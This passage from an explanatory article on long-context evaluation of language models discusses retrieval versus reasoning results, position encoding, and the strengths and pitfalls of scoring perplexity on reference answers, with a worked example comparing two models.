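| Programming | −3.1 | −4.8 | −1.8 |

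Most of the losses are small, and Gemini improved at mathematics. Claude's accuracy on general knowledge fell sharply to 14.6%, well below the 25% that guessing would give on questions with four options. The model may have refused to answer or used a format that the grader did not recognize, so the drop is probably not a failure of reasoning.

The researchers also blocked the models' attention to everything except the relevant information and the question, and performance still dropped by a similar amount. The only remaining difference from a short input was the distance between the information and the question, which suggests that position encoding is at least partly responsible. When the researchers had GPT-4o recite the relevant information and then answer from a short prompt containing it, its RULER scores rose by up to 4%.

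In the study, the models recited the information in one run and solved the problem in another, so they may have failed to look it up while solving the problem even though they could repeat it on request. Either way, a benchmark that tests only retrieval will overstate what these models can do with a long input. LongPPL may also overstate this if its key tokens mostly test copying.

### Perplexity on the reference answer

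Some models are too weak for any of these tasks. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* trains baseline models of about 112 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, in sequences of 4K tokens. It therefore measures perplexity on the reference answers to LongBench questions.

This is a compromise between the two approaches. Like LongPPL, it excludes the thousands of irrelevant tokens, but it doesn't need a reference model to identify the relevant ones. It can also show progress before a model gets any answers right. For example, if the probability of the right name rises from 0.1% to 5%, accuracy stays at zero while the loss on that token falls by 3.9 nats.

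The main problem is that the model sees the beginning of the correct answer while it predicts the rest. Suppose the answer to a question about the invented novel has five tokens, and the first is "Marsden":

| Model | Probability of "Marsden" | Probability of each later token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| Q | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.96 |

Model P has lower perplexity than model Q because it is better at completing the sentence, even though Q would name the right person and P almost certainly would not. Perplexity also penalizes a model that would have given the correct answer in other words. A single overconfident mistake can outweigh many right answers, as in the yes-or-no example with models X and Y.

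Answer perplexity is therefore easiest to justify for comparing small versions of one model that share a tokenizer, on questions whose short answers can be worded only one way. Evaluators could strengthen the measure by also scoring each answer without the document. If the loss hardly changes, the model was relying on information learned in training or on the form of the question.

A retrieval test is a useful addition to perplexity, even for very small models. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* introduces a memory that the model updates as it reads. In versions without full attention, this memory significantly lowered perplexity on long texts. Yet when these versions had read a text with five hidden numbers once and were asked for one of them, their accuracy was often below 10%. After a second reading, it rose above 50% in many cases.
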